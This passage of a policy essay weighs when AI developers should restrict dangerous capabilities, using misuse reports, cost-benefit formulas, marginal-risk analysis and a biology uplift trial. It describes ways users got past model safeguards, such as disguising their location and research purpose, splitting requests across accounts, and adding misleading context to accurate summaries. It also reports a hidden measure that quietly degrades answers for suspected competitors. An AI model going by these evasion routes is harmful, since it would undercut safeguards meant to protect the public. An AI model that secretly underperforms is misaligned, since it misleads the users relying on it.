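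This is what we would expect if the restrictions on the stronger models worked, but there are other explanations. Fable was on sale for less than three months of the period, and Mythos had few users. The report also covers only the misuse that Anthropic detected. The attackers still did a lot of damage with the other models. One group that Anthropic linked to Russian espionage targeted more than 20 organisations and used AI to rebuild its malware whenever security products detected it. If Fable passes an attacker's request to an Opus model, the attacker may still get useful help unless that model's own safeguards prevent it.

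Several cases show how little a provider can learn from a single account or request. In a Russia-based group building software for attack drones, eight of the nine accounts were used only for ordinary freelance work. Another user was buying goods for what Anthropic believes were Russian defence customers, but each request looked mundane. A user whom Anthropic linked to a Chinese arms manufacturer claimed to supply the US defence sector.

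Banning these users cut off their access to Claude, but couldn't take back the help they had already received. By the time Anthropic banned a group in Yemen that was developing guided rockets, the group had built simulation tools that no longer depended on Claude.

The biological cases were harder to judge. In May, a scientist asked Claude to help write a grant application for experiments on chikungunya, a virus spread by mosquitoes. WDBO quotes the report as describing gain-of-function research, which alters an organism to give it new or stronger properties. The experiments aimed to change how well the virus spreads and evades immunity. Anthropic blocked the request.

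Fox Business' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to use AI for biological weapons* notes that such research can help scientists develop vaccines and treatments, and quotes Anthropic as saying it is "often difficult to distinguish" beneficial from harmful uses. The New York Times' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons* reports that the company said it was not naming the scientists, their institutions or their countries partly because it was unsure of the scientists' aims.

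Anthropic banned the accounts associated with the work, and it did have other grounds for doing so. It says the scientists got around its block on users from certain regions and disguised the purpose of their research to evade its safeguards. An access rule gives a provider a more definite basis for a ban than a guess about someone's intentions. But evasion is weak evidence of a plan to build a weapon. A scientist in a blocked country who was working on a vaccine would also have to hide their location to use Claude, and might describe the work vaguely after a few refusals.

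The block seems easier to defend than any conclusion about the scientist, because Anthropic only needed to think that the experiments were too dangerous to help with without knowing more about who would run them. An honest researcher in a permitted country could in principle provide that information through the life sciences programme, but one in a blocked region cannot.

### A head start, and who hands it out

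The usual argument for giving defenders more access is that they need time. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* predicts that attackers will use AI at unprecedented speed and scale, and argues that trusted defenders should have the best models before that happens. A bank could then find and repair a flaw in its software before a criminal with a similar model looks for it.

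In early results, some of the Glasswing partners reported at least 129,000 verified vulnerabilities between April and July 2026. The total is rough because it comes from 33 reports by organisations that classified their findings in different ways. Anthropic thinks it is too low, since many partners aren't included. At Booz Allen, a consulting firm, one analyst used Mythos Preview to review eight systems in twelve days, which the firm says would otherwise have taken a larger team several months.

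However, the number of flaws found doesn't measure safety, because a flaw remains a danger until someone fixes it and users install the fix. Some of the criminals in Anthropic's misuse report raced to attack systems whose owners hadn't yet installed a published fix. Anthropic (2026) wrote in October, when launching a new programme for defending infrastructure, that Glasswing had not yet reduced cyber risk enough. If defenders find flaws much faster than they can repair them, the count overstates how much protection a head start gives.

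Approving more users spreads the benefit more widely but also adds risk. Chris Boehm of the security company Zero Networks told Help Net Security that a capability available to only 200 organisations "barely moves the needle for the industry". OpenAI now says that thousands of security professionals take part in Daybreak. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each approved account has a 0.1% chance per year of falling into the wrong hands, independently of the others. With 200 accounts, the chance of at least one such case in a year is about 18%. With 5,000 accounts, it is over 99%. Anyone running a large programme therefore has to assume that some bad actors will get in, and needs monitoring that can catch them.

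Another objection is that private companies choose who receives such powerful tools, and their choices can have large effects on people who had no part in them. eWeek's *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1* (2026) reports that Anthropic at first limited Mythos 5.1 to certain US organisations. A hospital in another country may run the same software as an American one and face the same attackers. Independent researchers can't apply for Red Team Access, even if they are better at finding flaws than some of the firms that can.

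Anthropic reviews each applicant for Specialized Access in collaboration with the US government. This adds some public oversight, but a foreign company may not want the US government to have a say in whether it can use the capability to test its own power grid.

Companies also have commercial interests in who uses their models. According to iTnews, Anthropic's Fable 5 includes a hidden measure that makes the model less useful to anyone who appears to be building a competing frontier AI. There may be safety reasons for slowing down other developers, but Anthropic also stands to gain. Because users aren't notified, they don't know to rephrase the request or apply for more access, can't challenge the restriction, and may blame their own work for the poor results.

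These objections are stronger against the way companies currently choose who gets access than against unequal access itself. If Anthropic gave Mythos to the public, attackers would get it along with the excluded hospital, and if it gave Mythos to nobody, someone else could still find the flaws that partners have found. Companies would make the choice fairer, without giving up the head start, if they published their criteria, told users whenever a restriction applied and allowed appeals to someone outside the company, though outside reviewers would find it as hard as Anthropic does to tell what an applicant intends.

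## When is restricting a capability justified?

Someone has to decide whether a model's most dangerous skills need restricting before a company can choose who gets them. Anderljung and Hazell offer a way for developers, governments and online platforms to make that decision. Their paper came out in 2023, and they published a later version with Moritz von Knebel in *AI & Society* in 2025.

### From capability to consequences

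Their Misuse Chain divides a misuse into stages. Suppose a man wants to humiliate a former partner with a fake sexual image of her. He first has to acquire the capabilities, which include an image model, a photograph of her and an account on a site where people will see the result. The image then does harm as it spreads. Afterwards he may face a response, such as a ban from the site or a criminal charge.

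People can intervene at each stage. A developer can train a model that is bad at producing such images, or check what he asks for. The site can detect the image and take it down, and a court can punish him. The first stage also includes measures against the non-AI capabilities. For example, if a social network verifies people's identity before they open an account, propaganda campaigns are harder to run, whether a person or a model writes the posts.

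A response to misuse can also change the rules for everyone. In 2019, a Harvard student used GPT-2 to submit 1,001 comments to a public consultation on Idaho's Medicaid programme, and officials took the comments seriously until the student told them how they were written. Partly because of this, the US government's public comment portal now uses CAPTCHAs, tests that tell people from software, which made the misuse harder without restricting GPT-2.

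Anderljung and Hazell generally prefer the later stages because more of the facts are known by then. A developer who gets a request to edit a photograph of a woman doesn't know who she is or what the user will do with the result, but a court can find out both. In *Preventing Harms From AI Misuse*, a summary of their paper, they give the example of a language model that refuses to write anything about violence. This would prevent some harmful text, but it would also stop someone from using the model to analyse a war novel. Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, adds that many harmful uses of AI, such as criminal impersonation and cyberattacks, are already illegal.

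### Three conditions for acting earlier

Sometimes the later measures aren't good enough. Nuclear weapons are difficult to defend against, and threatening to retaliate risks escalation, so governments try to stop more states from acquiring them. Anderljung and Hazell think similar reasoning partly explains US export controls on AI chips. The US government objects to some of China's uses of AI, such as domestic surveillance, but probably can't intervene once China has the chips.

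The second condition is that the harm is large, either compared with the benefits or in absolute terms. DeepNude, an app that removed people's clothes from photographs, did so little good that restricting it until it was useless would be no loss. The benefits of a drug-discovery model may well outweigh its harms, but a new chemical weapon would be so destructive that it is worth spending a lot on a precise restriction.

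The third condition is that the capability can be restricted in a targeted way, with little effect on legitimate users. *A Content-Based Framework for Cybersecurity Refusal Decisions in Large Language Models* (2026) argues that refusing requests by topic doesn't achieve this in cybersecurity, where the same help can serve attackers and defenders. It proposes assessing each request on several dimensions that bear on whether the answer would help attackers more than defenders. Other measures don't restrict the output but make it easier to intervene later. For instance, a provider can put an invisible watermark in its images so that websites can recognise them.

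It isn't clear whether all three conditions have to hold. The abstract of the 2023 paper lists them together, but in the summary Anderljung and Hazell write that restrictions are most warranted when "some or all" of them hold. The looser version seems right, because banning DeepNude would make sense even if nobody could devise a targeted restriction. But one condition may not be enough on its own, since even a perfectly targeted restriction is pointless if the misuse does no harm.

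Anderljung and Hazell also note that detection often works best if users don't know how it works, just as speed cameras work better if drivers don't know where they are. This conflicts with the argument in the previous section that companies should publish their criteria. A provider can partly resolve the conflict by publishing what it prohibits and who can apply for access while keeping its detection methods secret. But outsiders then can't easily check whether the restriction is as targeted as the provider claims.

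### Comparing harm prevented with value lost

Nearly every measure against misuse hinders some legitimate use, which Anderljung and Hazell call the Misuse-Use Tradeoff. Both the use lost and the misuse prevented can affect other people. If academics lose access to advanced models, for example, society will learn less about those models' flaws. Preventing misuse can also help legitimate users. Researchers at Microsoft and Google estimated that people would encounter 300 times as much spam if companies didn't invest in stopping it, which would make email much less useful.

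Let $M$ be the number of misuses, $H$ the average harm from each, $c$ the share that the restriction catches, and $e_M$ the fraction of the harm that it removes when it catches one. The harm prevented is the product of these four numbers. For legitimate uses, let $U$ be their number, $B$ their average benefit, $f$ the share that the restriction catches by mistake and $e_U$ the fraction of the benefit lost each time. Dividing the harm prevented by the value lost gives

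$$\frac{M H c\,e_M}{U B f\,e_U} \;=\; \frac{M H}{U B} \times \frac{c\,e_M}{f\,e_U}.$$

Anderljung and Hazell call the first factor on the right the Value Ratio and the second the Targetedness Ratio. If their product is above 1, the harm the restriction prevents outweighs the value of the lost use, before counting the fixed costs of building and running the restriction.

The 2023 paper's verbal definition of the Targetedness Ratio inverts its equation. The wording divides the percentage loss in use value by the percentage reduction in harm, so a better restriction would get a lower score. The equation must be the intended definition, since the paper elsewhere treats a high ratio as desirable.

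In the earlier invented example, a service receives a million requests, 10 of them misuse. If an average legitimate request is worth one unit and an average misuse does 10,000 units of harm, the Value Ratio is about 0.1. The table compares two filters, assuming that blocking a request removes all of its harm or value.

| | Classifier | Keyword list |
|---|---|---|
| Misuse caught | 90% | 60% |
| Legitimate requests blocked | 0.05% | 10% |
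| Harm prevented | 90,000 | 60,000 |
| Value lost | about 500 | about 100,000 |
| Harm prevented ÷ value lost | about 180 | about 0.6 |

The classifier is clearly worth having, although only about one in 57 of its blocks is correct. The keyword list does more harm than it prevents.

The Value Ratio of 0.1 means that, without any restriction, the service does ten times as much good as harm. If the ratio were above 1, shutting the service down would be better than leaving it alone, which is roughly the argument against DeepNude.

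When two restrictions both score above 1, a provider should choose between them by subtracting the value lost from the harm prevented, because the one with the higher score isn't always better. Suppose that instead of refusing flagged requests, the provider sends them to a weaker model that preserves 80% of the benefit and 20% of the harm, as in the previous section's example. The score rises from 180 to about 720, because legitimate users lose much less. But refusing prevents 90,000 units of harm and loses 500 units of value, while using the weaker model prevents 72,000 and loses 100, so refusing is better by 17,600 units.

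A second restriction can prevent only the harm that the first one misses. The classifier misses one misuse, so adding a keyword list can prevent at most 10,000 units of harm. If the list still catches 60% of that, it prevents an expected 6,000 units, for roughly the same 100,000 units of lost value, and its score falls to 0.06. The first of the three conditions enters the formula in the same way, because if websites or the police already prevent most of the harm, less remains for a restriction on the model to prevent.

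Developers rarely publish estimates of this kind. According to *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024), they increasingly rely on capability thresholds, like OpenAI's High and Critical levels. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, takes a similar approach. If tests show that a model lacks a dangerous capability, the developer can argue that it doesn't need heightened protections against misuse. A threshold is easier to apply than the formula, but it leaves out the burden on legitimate users. A developer could therefore meet its own policy with a filter as blunt as the keyword list.

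### Predicting toxins

Anderljung and Hazell apply their framework to three cases. The first is a 2021 experiment in which two researchers had MegaSyn, a drug-discovery model that normally avoids toxic molecules, search for them instead. After a few hours on a 2015 laptop, it had listed over 40,000, including some it predicted would be deadlier than the nerve agent VX.

Anderljung and Hazell suggest offering such models only through an API, with a filter that blocks molecules above a certain toxicity. Researchers working on antidotes could apply for an exemption, and the provider would keep a log that could help the police. Anderljung and Hazell think controls outside the model are probably even more important, such as requiring custom chemical manufacturers to screen orders.

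The conditions support this filter fairly well. The harm could be severe, and little can be done to protect people once an attack is under way. The filter should also be well targeted, because most drug developers are trying to avoid toxic molecules anyway. It would be a bigger obstacle for researchers working on drugs that rely on toxicity, such as some cancer treatments, so they would need exemptions too.

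The difficult term is $e_M$, the fraction of the harm removed when the filter catches an attacker. The researchers built MegaSyn from public data and software, so an attacker with similar skills could do the same. Anderljung and Hazell reply that it still helps to reduce the number of people who can do it. Physical controls are less affected by this problem, since someone with a list of molecules still has to make one.

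### Harmful images

Anderljung and Hazell are sceptical of prompt filters for image models, which may block "breast stroke" but allow a bloody scene that the user describes indirectly. They expect such filters to produce many more false positives than true positives. By their own formula, a filter like this could still be justified, since the classifier in the example above also produces more false positives than true positives and is still worthwhile.

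They prefer measures that make images easier to trace. Besides watermarks, they suggest giving each copy of a model its own fingerprint, so that investigators can link an image to the person who received that copy. A developer could also train a classifier to recognise a model's images and keep the classifier behind an API, where it would be harder for people to practise evading it. They recommend that developers release image generators widely only once such safeguards exist.

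Labelling and removal work better for some images than for others. A fake photograph of a politician does harm mainly if people believe it, so labelling it as AI-generated removes much of the harm. But a fake sexual image of a real woman can humiliate her even if everyone knows it is fake, and people may have saved copies before a website removes it. Because these later measures are much weaker for sexual images, the case for restricting the capability is stronger. Most users would also lose little from a ban on sexualised edits of real people. For these reasons, the EU's coming prohibition on systems that generate non-consensual intimate images seems easier to defend than a ban on all realistic pictures of politicians.

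### Spear phishing

Spear phishing means tricking someone into revealing sensitive information with a message tailored to them. It used to take a lot of work for each victim. In 2018, researchers built a system that wrote phishing tweets tailored to each target. It was much faster than a human operator, and in a small experiment people clicked on its links about as often as on the human's.

Anderljung and Hazell don't think developers should try to stop models from writing phishing emails. A phishing email can look just like a marketing email, so a filter would interfere with ordinary business. A determined criminal could also fine-tune a model to get around the restriction. They would rather have providers log suspicious requests and investigate users who make them repeatedly.

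Detecting AI-written text is another option, but an early OpenAI classifier caught only 26% of it and wrongly flagged 9% of human writing. Even if every AI-written email were malicious, blocking flagged emails would have a Targetedness Ratio below 3. Anderljung and Hazell think the most effective measures may be email filters that check for signs of fraud, such as a sender address that resembles one of the recipient's contacts. These filters don't need to determine whether a model wrote the message.

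The conditions therefore support logging but not blocking, because a block on the model would be poorly targeted and defences already exist at later stages. However, Anderljung and Hazell leave open whether attackers or defenders will gain more from better AI. The numbers in the formula are also hard to estimate. The UK AI Security Institute's *An evaluation framework for AI misuse in fraud and cybercrime* notes that criminals have reportedly used language models for phishing, but that fraudsters often hide what they do and reports don't always identify the model.

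### When a few cases dominate the average

The formula uses the average harm per misuse. For some subjects, though, almost all of that average comes from events that have never happened. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a typical misuse does 10 units of harm but has a tiny chance of leading to a catastrophe that does 10 billion. Everything else is the same as in the table above.

| Chance that a misuse leads to catastrophe | Average harm per misuse | Score of the classifier | Score of the keyword list |
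|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 million | 110 | about 2 | about 0.007 |
| 1 in 1 million | 10,010 | about 180 | about 0.6 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1,000,010 | about 18,000 | about 60 |

Nobody could measure such probabilities directly. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes three kinds of evidence about how likely a misuse is: whether a system can do the task, how well it does it, and whether people have used it that way. There is no evidence of the third kind for a catastrophe that hasn't happened.

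Leaving such events out until there is better evidence amounts to assigning them a probability of zero. Kolt (2024) argues that large-scale harms from AI, such as risks to critical infrastructure, already get far fewer resources than well-documented ones. There is also a psychological reason to expect this neglect. TDWI's *What Dual Use Means for AI Development* (2026) observes that the burden of a restriction on legitimate users is concrete and immediate, while the harm from misuse is probabilistic and spread out. For example, a researcher can complain about a refusal, but nobody can identify an attack that the restriction prevented.

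A better response is to estimate the harm in parts. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) proposes dividing cyber and biological misuse into representative scenarios, then estimating the expected harm in each with and without AI. The estimates use indicators such as benchmark scores to approximate what the model can do, and also account for how the developer releases it. They will still be very uncertain, but other people can see which assumptions matter and revise them.

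The classifier scores above 1 in all three rows of the table, so people who disagree about the risk by a factor of 10,000 could still agree to use it, although they would disagree about the keyword list. This is a good reason to develop precise restrictions where the risk is very uncertain.

Multiplying averages can also mislead because it works only if the restriction is equally good at catching harmless amateurs and dangerous experts, and equally likely to block trivial and valuable uses. Both conditions seem unlikely to hold. Rescorla (2026) argues that it isn't practical to prevent misuse by sophisticated users, who may be responsible for most of the expected harm. Mistaken blocks fall largely on specialists such as virologists and security researchers.

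Suppose the classifier catches 90% of misuses but, because it mostly catches amateurs, prevents only 10% of the harm. That is 10,000 units of harm instead of 90,000, so its score falls from 180 to 20. Suppose also that the requests it wrongly blocks are worth 100 times as much as the average request. The value lost rises from 500 to 50,000, and the score falls to 0.2. The classifier's published rates are still 90% and 0.05%, but it now does more harm than good. A developer therefore needs to know who gets past a restriction and who gets blocked by it, as well as how often each happens.

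### Who gains, and who bears the harm

Another problem with adding up benefits and harms is that a capability often benefits some people and harms others. If a million users each get a little amusement from an app that undresses people in photographs, their total enjoyment could outweigh the suffering of a few hundred victims. Most people would still want to ban the app, because the victims never agreed to suffer for other people's entertainment.

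A defender of the formula could reply that a realistic figure for humiliation and fear would turn the total against the app. That may well be true here, but the right answer would still depend on how many people enjoy the app. It seems better to consider separately who benefits and who is harmed. Anthropic's *Our approach to understanding and addressing AI harms* moves in this direction by considering which populations are affected and listing people's autonomy separately from effects on society.

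The same concern can count against a restriction. When a provider withholds a hacking tool, much of the harm falls on the foreign hospital from the previous section, and letting the hospital apply for access helps only if it can meet the requirements.

How the benefits and harms are distributed also affects who should decide. A developer earns money from legitimate use, while outsiders suffer most of the harm from misuse, so it may restrict too little. In some cases it may restrict too much, because a scandal would hurt the company more than wasting a researcher's time would.

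Anderljung and Hazell use credit card fraud to show how the law can change these incentives. US law limits a cardholder's loss from an unauthorised payment, usually to $50, which gives banks a reason to invest in preventing fraud. Similar liability for AI developers would give them a stronger reason to prevent misuse, but without some way of counting wrongful refusals, it could also lead them to make their models refuse too much.

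### Whether access to information is a right

Some people hold that there is a right to seek information, and that a government or company shouldn't withhold it just because the total harm would be slightly greater than the total benefit. On this view, the student in the earlier example is entitled to learn how viruses spread even if one of the other people asking wants to start an outbreak, because the student has done nothing wrong and the police are responsible for punishing the attacker.

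Human rights law gives this claim weight but doesn't make it absolute. Article 19 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights protects the freedom to seek and receive information, but allows governments to restrict it by law when necessary for purposes such as national security, public health or protecting other people's rights. A restriction on detailed help with weapons could plausibly pass that test, but one on all of virology probably couldn't. Someone who rejects weighing harms against benefits can therefore still use the third condition and ask whether a narrower restriction would be enough.

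The covenant binds governments, not companies, and a company that declines to answer a question hasn't stopped anyone from reading about the subject elsewhere. This is a strong reply while libraries and search engines are good alternatives, but it will weaken if people come to depend on a few AI systems to find and explain information. The Integrity Institute's *Examining Constitutional AI* suggests that documents like the one Anthropic uses to set out Claude's values should address human rights principles more explicitly if they are to serve as governance documents.

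That document also sets limits that hold however the costs and benefits add up, but these limits are meant to prevent harm. Anthropic wants Claude to weigh competing values in most decisions, yet tells it never to provide significant uplift to a bioweapons attack. A fixed rule makes sense where an error could be catastrophic and attackers can invent persuasive reasons for an exception. Applying the rule still takes judgement, because somebody has to decide what counts as significant uplift.

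Restricting information may also concentrate power. *Thoughts on governing catastrophic AI misuse risk*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, warns that blanket or permanent limits on who can use AI models could centralise power and leave society less resilient. It favours milder arrangements, such as giving defenders access first. LawAI's *Mapping AI Policy* treats concentration of power as a separate factor in choosing a policy, and notes that a less centralised AI industry may be harder to police. The formula has no term for this risk. The risk is small for a filter on information about nerve agents and much larger for a rule that lets a few firms decide who can use the most capable models, so it seems reasonable to demand stronger evidence for such a rule.

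### Drones, chemicals and DNA

Governments and companies already restrict other dual-use goods. Anderljung and Hazell mention commercial drones, which come with "geofences", virtual boundaries that trigger a warning and make the drone hover in place. A geofence can be well targeted because a drone can measure its location, which is a large part of what makes a flight dangerous. A language model cannot measure its user's purpose in a comparable way.

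Chemical weapons are a closer comparison. Much of the export control system connected to the Chemical Weapons Convention restricts access to dangerous chemicals and their precursors (the substances used to make them), rather than information about how toxic they are or how to make them. The treaty treats some chemicals used in the last stage of production as weapons themselves. Restricting the chemicals is sensible because many doctors and students need to know about toxicity, while far fewer people need a tonne of a particular precursor.

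The comparison suggests that a developer can be less strict with chemical knowledge than with a skill that needs no physical ingredients. Someone attacking a computer network, for example, doesn't have to order anything that a supplier could check. But defenders can repair software before an attack, so controls on materials aren't the only later protection that matters.

In biology, the corresponding control is DNA synthesis screening. Companies that make DNA to order compare each request with the sequences of dangerous organisms, and may also check who the customer is. Screening combines something like an output filter with an access rule, and the company knows exactly what it is about to supply. Most customers whose orders don't match a dangerous sequence should hardly notice the check.

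CSIS's *Opportunities to Strengthen U.S. Biosecurity from AI-Enabled Bioterrorism* explains that US screening relies on fixed lists of regulated organisms and toxins, with about 150 entries for international orders and fewer for domestic ones. This is a weakness because a specialised biological AI model might eventually help someone design a dangerous organism that isn't on any list. CSIS considered this capability well beyond the AI systems of the time, but thought it might be closer than it seemed.

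The rules also have gaps. Legis1 (2026) reports that the 2024 US screening framework covers only federally funded work, though an industry group voluntarily covers some of the rest. In May 2025 the White House ordered a revision within 90 days, but as of July 2026 the Congressional Research Service couldn't determine whether the responsible office had completed it.

In January 2026, Senators Tom Cotton and Amy Klobuchar introduced the *Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act of 2026*, which would have the Secretary of Commerce regulate DNA providers. The providers would have to screen both orders and customers, according to *Senate Bill Would Establish Federal Biotechnology Security Framework* (Bergeson and Hutton, 2026). The American Institute of Physics lists no action on the bill since its introduction.

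If every provider had to screen its orders, developers could rely more on that later check and let their models answer more biology questions. As long as some providers can still skip screening, the first of the three conditions is easier to meet in biology, and developers have a better case for restricting their models.

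## Does a restriction prevent harm if the same help is available elsewhere?

A blocked attacker can turn to a search engine, a textbook or another company's model, but the cost-benefit calculation in the previous section assumes that the attacker gives up. The harm a restriction prevents therefore depends on the model's marginal risk, which is the risk it adds beyond what people can already do with other tools.

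### Six steps for assessing marginal risk

*On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) divides the assessment of marginal risk into six steps. The paper is about open-weight models, but a developer can use the same steps to assess any restriction. The table shows how the paper applies the steps to two kinds of misuse.

| Step | Automated search for software flaws | Fake sexual images of real people |
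|---|---|---|
| Identify the threat | Hackers, from individuals to state-backed groups, look for flaws to exploit | Individuals and online groups alter pictures of acquaintances or public figures |
| Existing risk without open models | Attackers already have automated tools | People already used Photoshop and face-swapping; one Telegram bot had made over 100,000 sexualised images of women |
| Existing defences | Defenders can run the same tools first, and companies pay for reports of flaws | Websites can take images down, but the software runs on ordinary devices |
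| Evidence of marginal risk | No known case of malicious users succeeding with open models | Vast numbers of images and many real victims |
| Ease of defending against the new risk | Fairly easy, since models also help defenders | Hard, since image models can run on a phone |
| Uncertainty and assumptions | Defenders will keep better access to the best tools | People will go on misusing models that are already public |

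Kapoor and colleagues concluded that open models added little risk in the first case and considerable risk in the second. People could already make such images with Photoshop, but that takes skill. Once someone has fine-tuned a model to draw a particular woman, people without that skill can make them too. An alternative therefore counts as a real substitute only if the same person could use it about as easily.

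They also checked seven earlier studies of misuse against the six steps and found six of the studies incomplete. Those studies may still have been right about the danger, but they hadn't shown how much of it came from open models.

The findings on software are now out of date. Epoch AI's research page *Open-weight models* describes an October 2026 test of GLM-5.3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai. The model turned security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users had received the fixes, for roughly $1,000 each. Researchers ran the test, so it isn't evidence of misuse, but it weakens the assumption that defenders will stay ahead.

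Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge that their framework doesn't weigh the added risk against the benefits of releasing a model, and that it can't cover risks nobody has thought of.

### Harm that depends on context

An attacker may not need another tool. Narayanan and Kapoor argue in *AI safety is not a model property* that an attacker can often get help from a restricted model without breaking its rules, because the harm depends on information the model doesn't have. In phishing, for example, the only malicious part may be an attachment that someone adds to the model's harmless text.

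A propagandist can also get around a model that refuses to write anything false by asking it to summarise news stories accurately and adding the misleading context afterwards. Narayanan and Kapoor cite research which found that true but misleading content on social media increased vaccine hesitancy 50 times as much as false content did.

Like Anderljung and Hazell, they conclude that most defences belong at later stages, where attackers use the output. They make an exception for content that is harmful whatever anyone does with it, such as sexual images of children. They first listed non-consensual intimate images as another exception, then withdrew the example because a model can't know whether someone consented. They still think refusing to generate any nudes is a worthwhile trade-off, but that refusing to write any emails would be hard to justify.

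Cullen O'Keefe replied in *AI safety is sometimes a model property* (2024) that some safety measures make sense in the model and others in the system around it or where people use it, so a blanket statement either way is unhelpful. This seems right, and Narayanan and Kapoor's own exceptions support this view.

A restriction can also prevent some harm by removing the easiest source of help. Someone who has to find an open-weight model, get hardware to run it and work out which answers are wrong may lose interest or make a mistake. Anthropic's September 2026 misuse report gives this some support, since the criminals it describes used Claude when they could have downloaded a capable open-weight model. But the report could include only people who had chosen Claude, so it can't show how many others went elsewhere.

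### Adding substitutes to the calculation

Let $s$ be the share of blocked misusers who succeed with another tool and do the same harm. The restriction prevents only the remaining harm, so the earlier ratio of harm prevented to value lost becomes

$$(1-s) \times \frac{M H}{U B} \times \frac{c\,e_M}{f\,e_U}.$$

The classifier in the earlier invented example scored about 180. Its score falls below 1 only when $s$ exceeds about 99.4%, so it would be worth having even if nearly every attacker had an alternative. A restriction that scores 2 stops being worthwhile once $s$ reaches 50%. The availability of the same help elsewhere is therefore a good argument against a blunt restriction, but it often isn't enough to rule out a precise one.

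A restriction loses less of its benefit when the substitute is less useful to attackers than the restricted model. Suppose 90% of blocked attackers switch to a tool that lets them do half as much harm, and the rest give up. The restriction then still prevents 55% of the harm it would prevent if there were no substitute.

Legitimate users can switch too. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that Hugging Face used GLM-5.2, the predecessor of GLM-5.3, to help defend itself during the July 2026 break-in. If a share $r$ of wrongly blocked users find an equally good tool, the factor $(1-s)$ becomes

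$$\frac{1-s}{1-r}.$$

If 90% of both groups switch, the classifier's score stays at 180, so the restriction is still worth having. But it prevents 9,000 units of harm instead of 90,000, and legitimate users lose about 50 units instead of 500.

The value of $s$ also depends on what other developers do. Suppose five companies offer models with the same dangerous skill. Each can truthfully say that restricting its own model would achieve almost nothing, because attackers would use the other four. But if all five restrict the skill, attackers can't get it from any of them. Judging each company's decision separately could therefore leave all five models unrestricted, which is a good argument for common rules.

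### How quickly open-weight models catch up

In May 2026, Epoch AI estimated that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January. For each day, its researchers took the best open-weight model available and looked for the most recent date on which the leading model wasn't significantly better. This method favors open-weight models, because it counts one as having caught up if it wins at least 5% of comparisons based on resampled benchmark scores. Requiring a strictly higher estimated score increases the gap to six months.

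Epoch AI thinks even this may understate the gap, since open-weight models tend to do worse on private tests and companies don't always release their best closed models. A LessWrong post, *How far behind are open models?*, found that public benchmarks understate the gap by almost a factor of two. However, private testers often run open-weight models through outside hosting services, which may have lowered the models' scores.

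In a newer comparison, *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) calculated that on 3 December the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind the leading closed models, and that another, Amazon Ergo, was 177 days behind.

General scores may not reflect dangerous skills, so the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) measured how far open-weight models trail closed ones in cybersecurity. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July 2026, found that the open-weight model GLM-5.2 performed about as well on 70 short tasks as closed models released four months earlier. On simulated attacks against whole networks, it matched a model released almost seven months earlier. In 2025, AISI had measured a gap of six to ten months.

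Cost is unlikely to stop an attacker from switching to an open-weight model. AISI estimates that a long attack exercise cost $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, a weaker open-weight model. The open-weight models' safeguards hardly hindered the testers.

Later tests don't show the gap closing further. In October, Epoch AI put GLM-5.3, the top open-weight model on its cybersecurity index, six to seven months behind. AISI and its US counterpart CAISI tested Kimi K3, an earlier model in the Kimi series. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that the model beat GLM-5.2 on offensive tasks but was far behind the leading American models. CAISI had also judged GLM-5.2 significantly less capable than the strongest closed American models.

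Open-weight models that are only a few months behind closed models can still be much less capable if closed models have just improved sharply. AISI saw some of its largest jumps in April 2026, with Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, and it warns that its results don't predict whether open-weight models will match them.

These measurements suggest how $s$ changes over time, although they don't give its value. Suppose a company restricts a model for 24 months. There is no substitute until an equally capable open-weight model appears after four months, and from then on 90% of blocked attackers switch to it. Over the two years, the restriction prevents a quarter of the harm it would have prevented without the substitute, and two-thirds of that benefit comes in the first four months. If the open-weight model takes seven months to appear, the restriction prevents about 36%.

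### What the laboratory trial measured

An attacker may also succeed with the internet alone. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial of how much models help. From June to August 2025, 153 people with little laboratory experience worked on five tasks that together resemble making a virus from its genetic sequence. They had 39 four-hour sessions in a fully equipped laboratory. The only instruction they received was safety training and the goal of each task.

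Half the participants could use only the internet, and the other half could also use the best models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. The models ran without safety classifiers, so the trial gives some idea of how much help classifiers could have blocked for people like these.

The main measure was how many people completed the three central tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a virus. Four of the 77 people with models did so (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without (6.6%), a difference that could easily be due to chance. In the group with models, 68.8% succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55.3% in the other group. A larger share of the group with models also reached 21 of the 22 intermediate steps the team tracked.

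Because so few people finished, the team later pooled the results from all five tasks. They estimated that access to a model makes success on a typical task 1.42 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62, so the result is compatible with no benefit or with a benefit that more than doubles the chance of success.

This estimate can be turned into a rough value for $s$. If a model makes people $u$ times as likely to succeed, and nobody who would have succeeded without it fails because of it, then

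$$s = \frac{1}{u}.$$

With $u$ at its central estimate of 1.42, about 70% of those who succeed with the model would have succeeded without it, so a classifier that scores 180 before this adjustment would score about 53 after it. At the top of the interval, the share who would have succeeded anyway is 38%. At the bottom, the model doesn't help, so blocking it would prevent no harm.

The trial was also less sensitive than planned. The team had expected 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the other group to complete the central tasks. Actual completion rates were low, which left only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. The lack of a significant difference is therefore weak evidence that the models had no effect.

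Newer models might help more. Participants started with models such as o3 and Claude Opus 4, and GPT-5 became available only about two weeks before the study ended. The participants' inexperience probably mattered too. Hong and colleagues suggest that novices may not recognise a wrong answer or know what to ask next. Of the participants with access to models, 40% never uploaded a picture to one. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model. A trained biologist might get much more out of the same model, so the team warns against treating the result as a worst-case estimate.

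The trial also didn't test how much a model would help with obtaining materials or setting up a laboratory, both of which an attacker would have to do.

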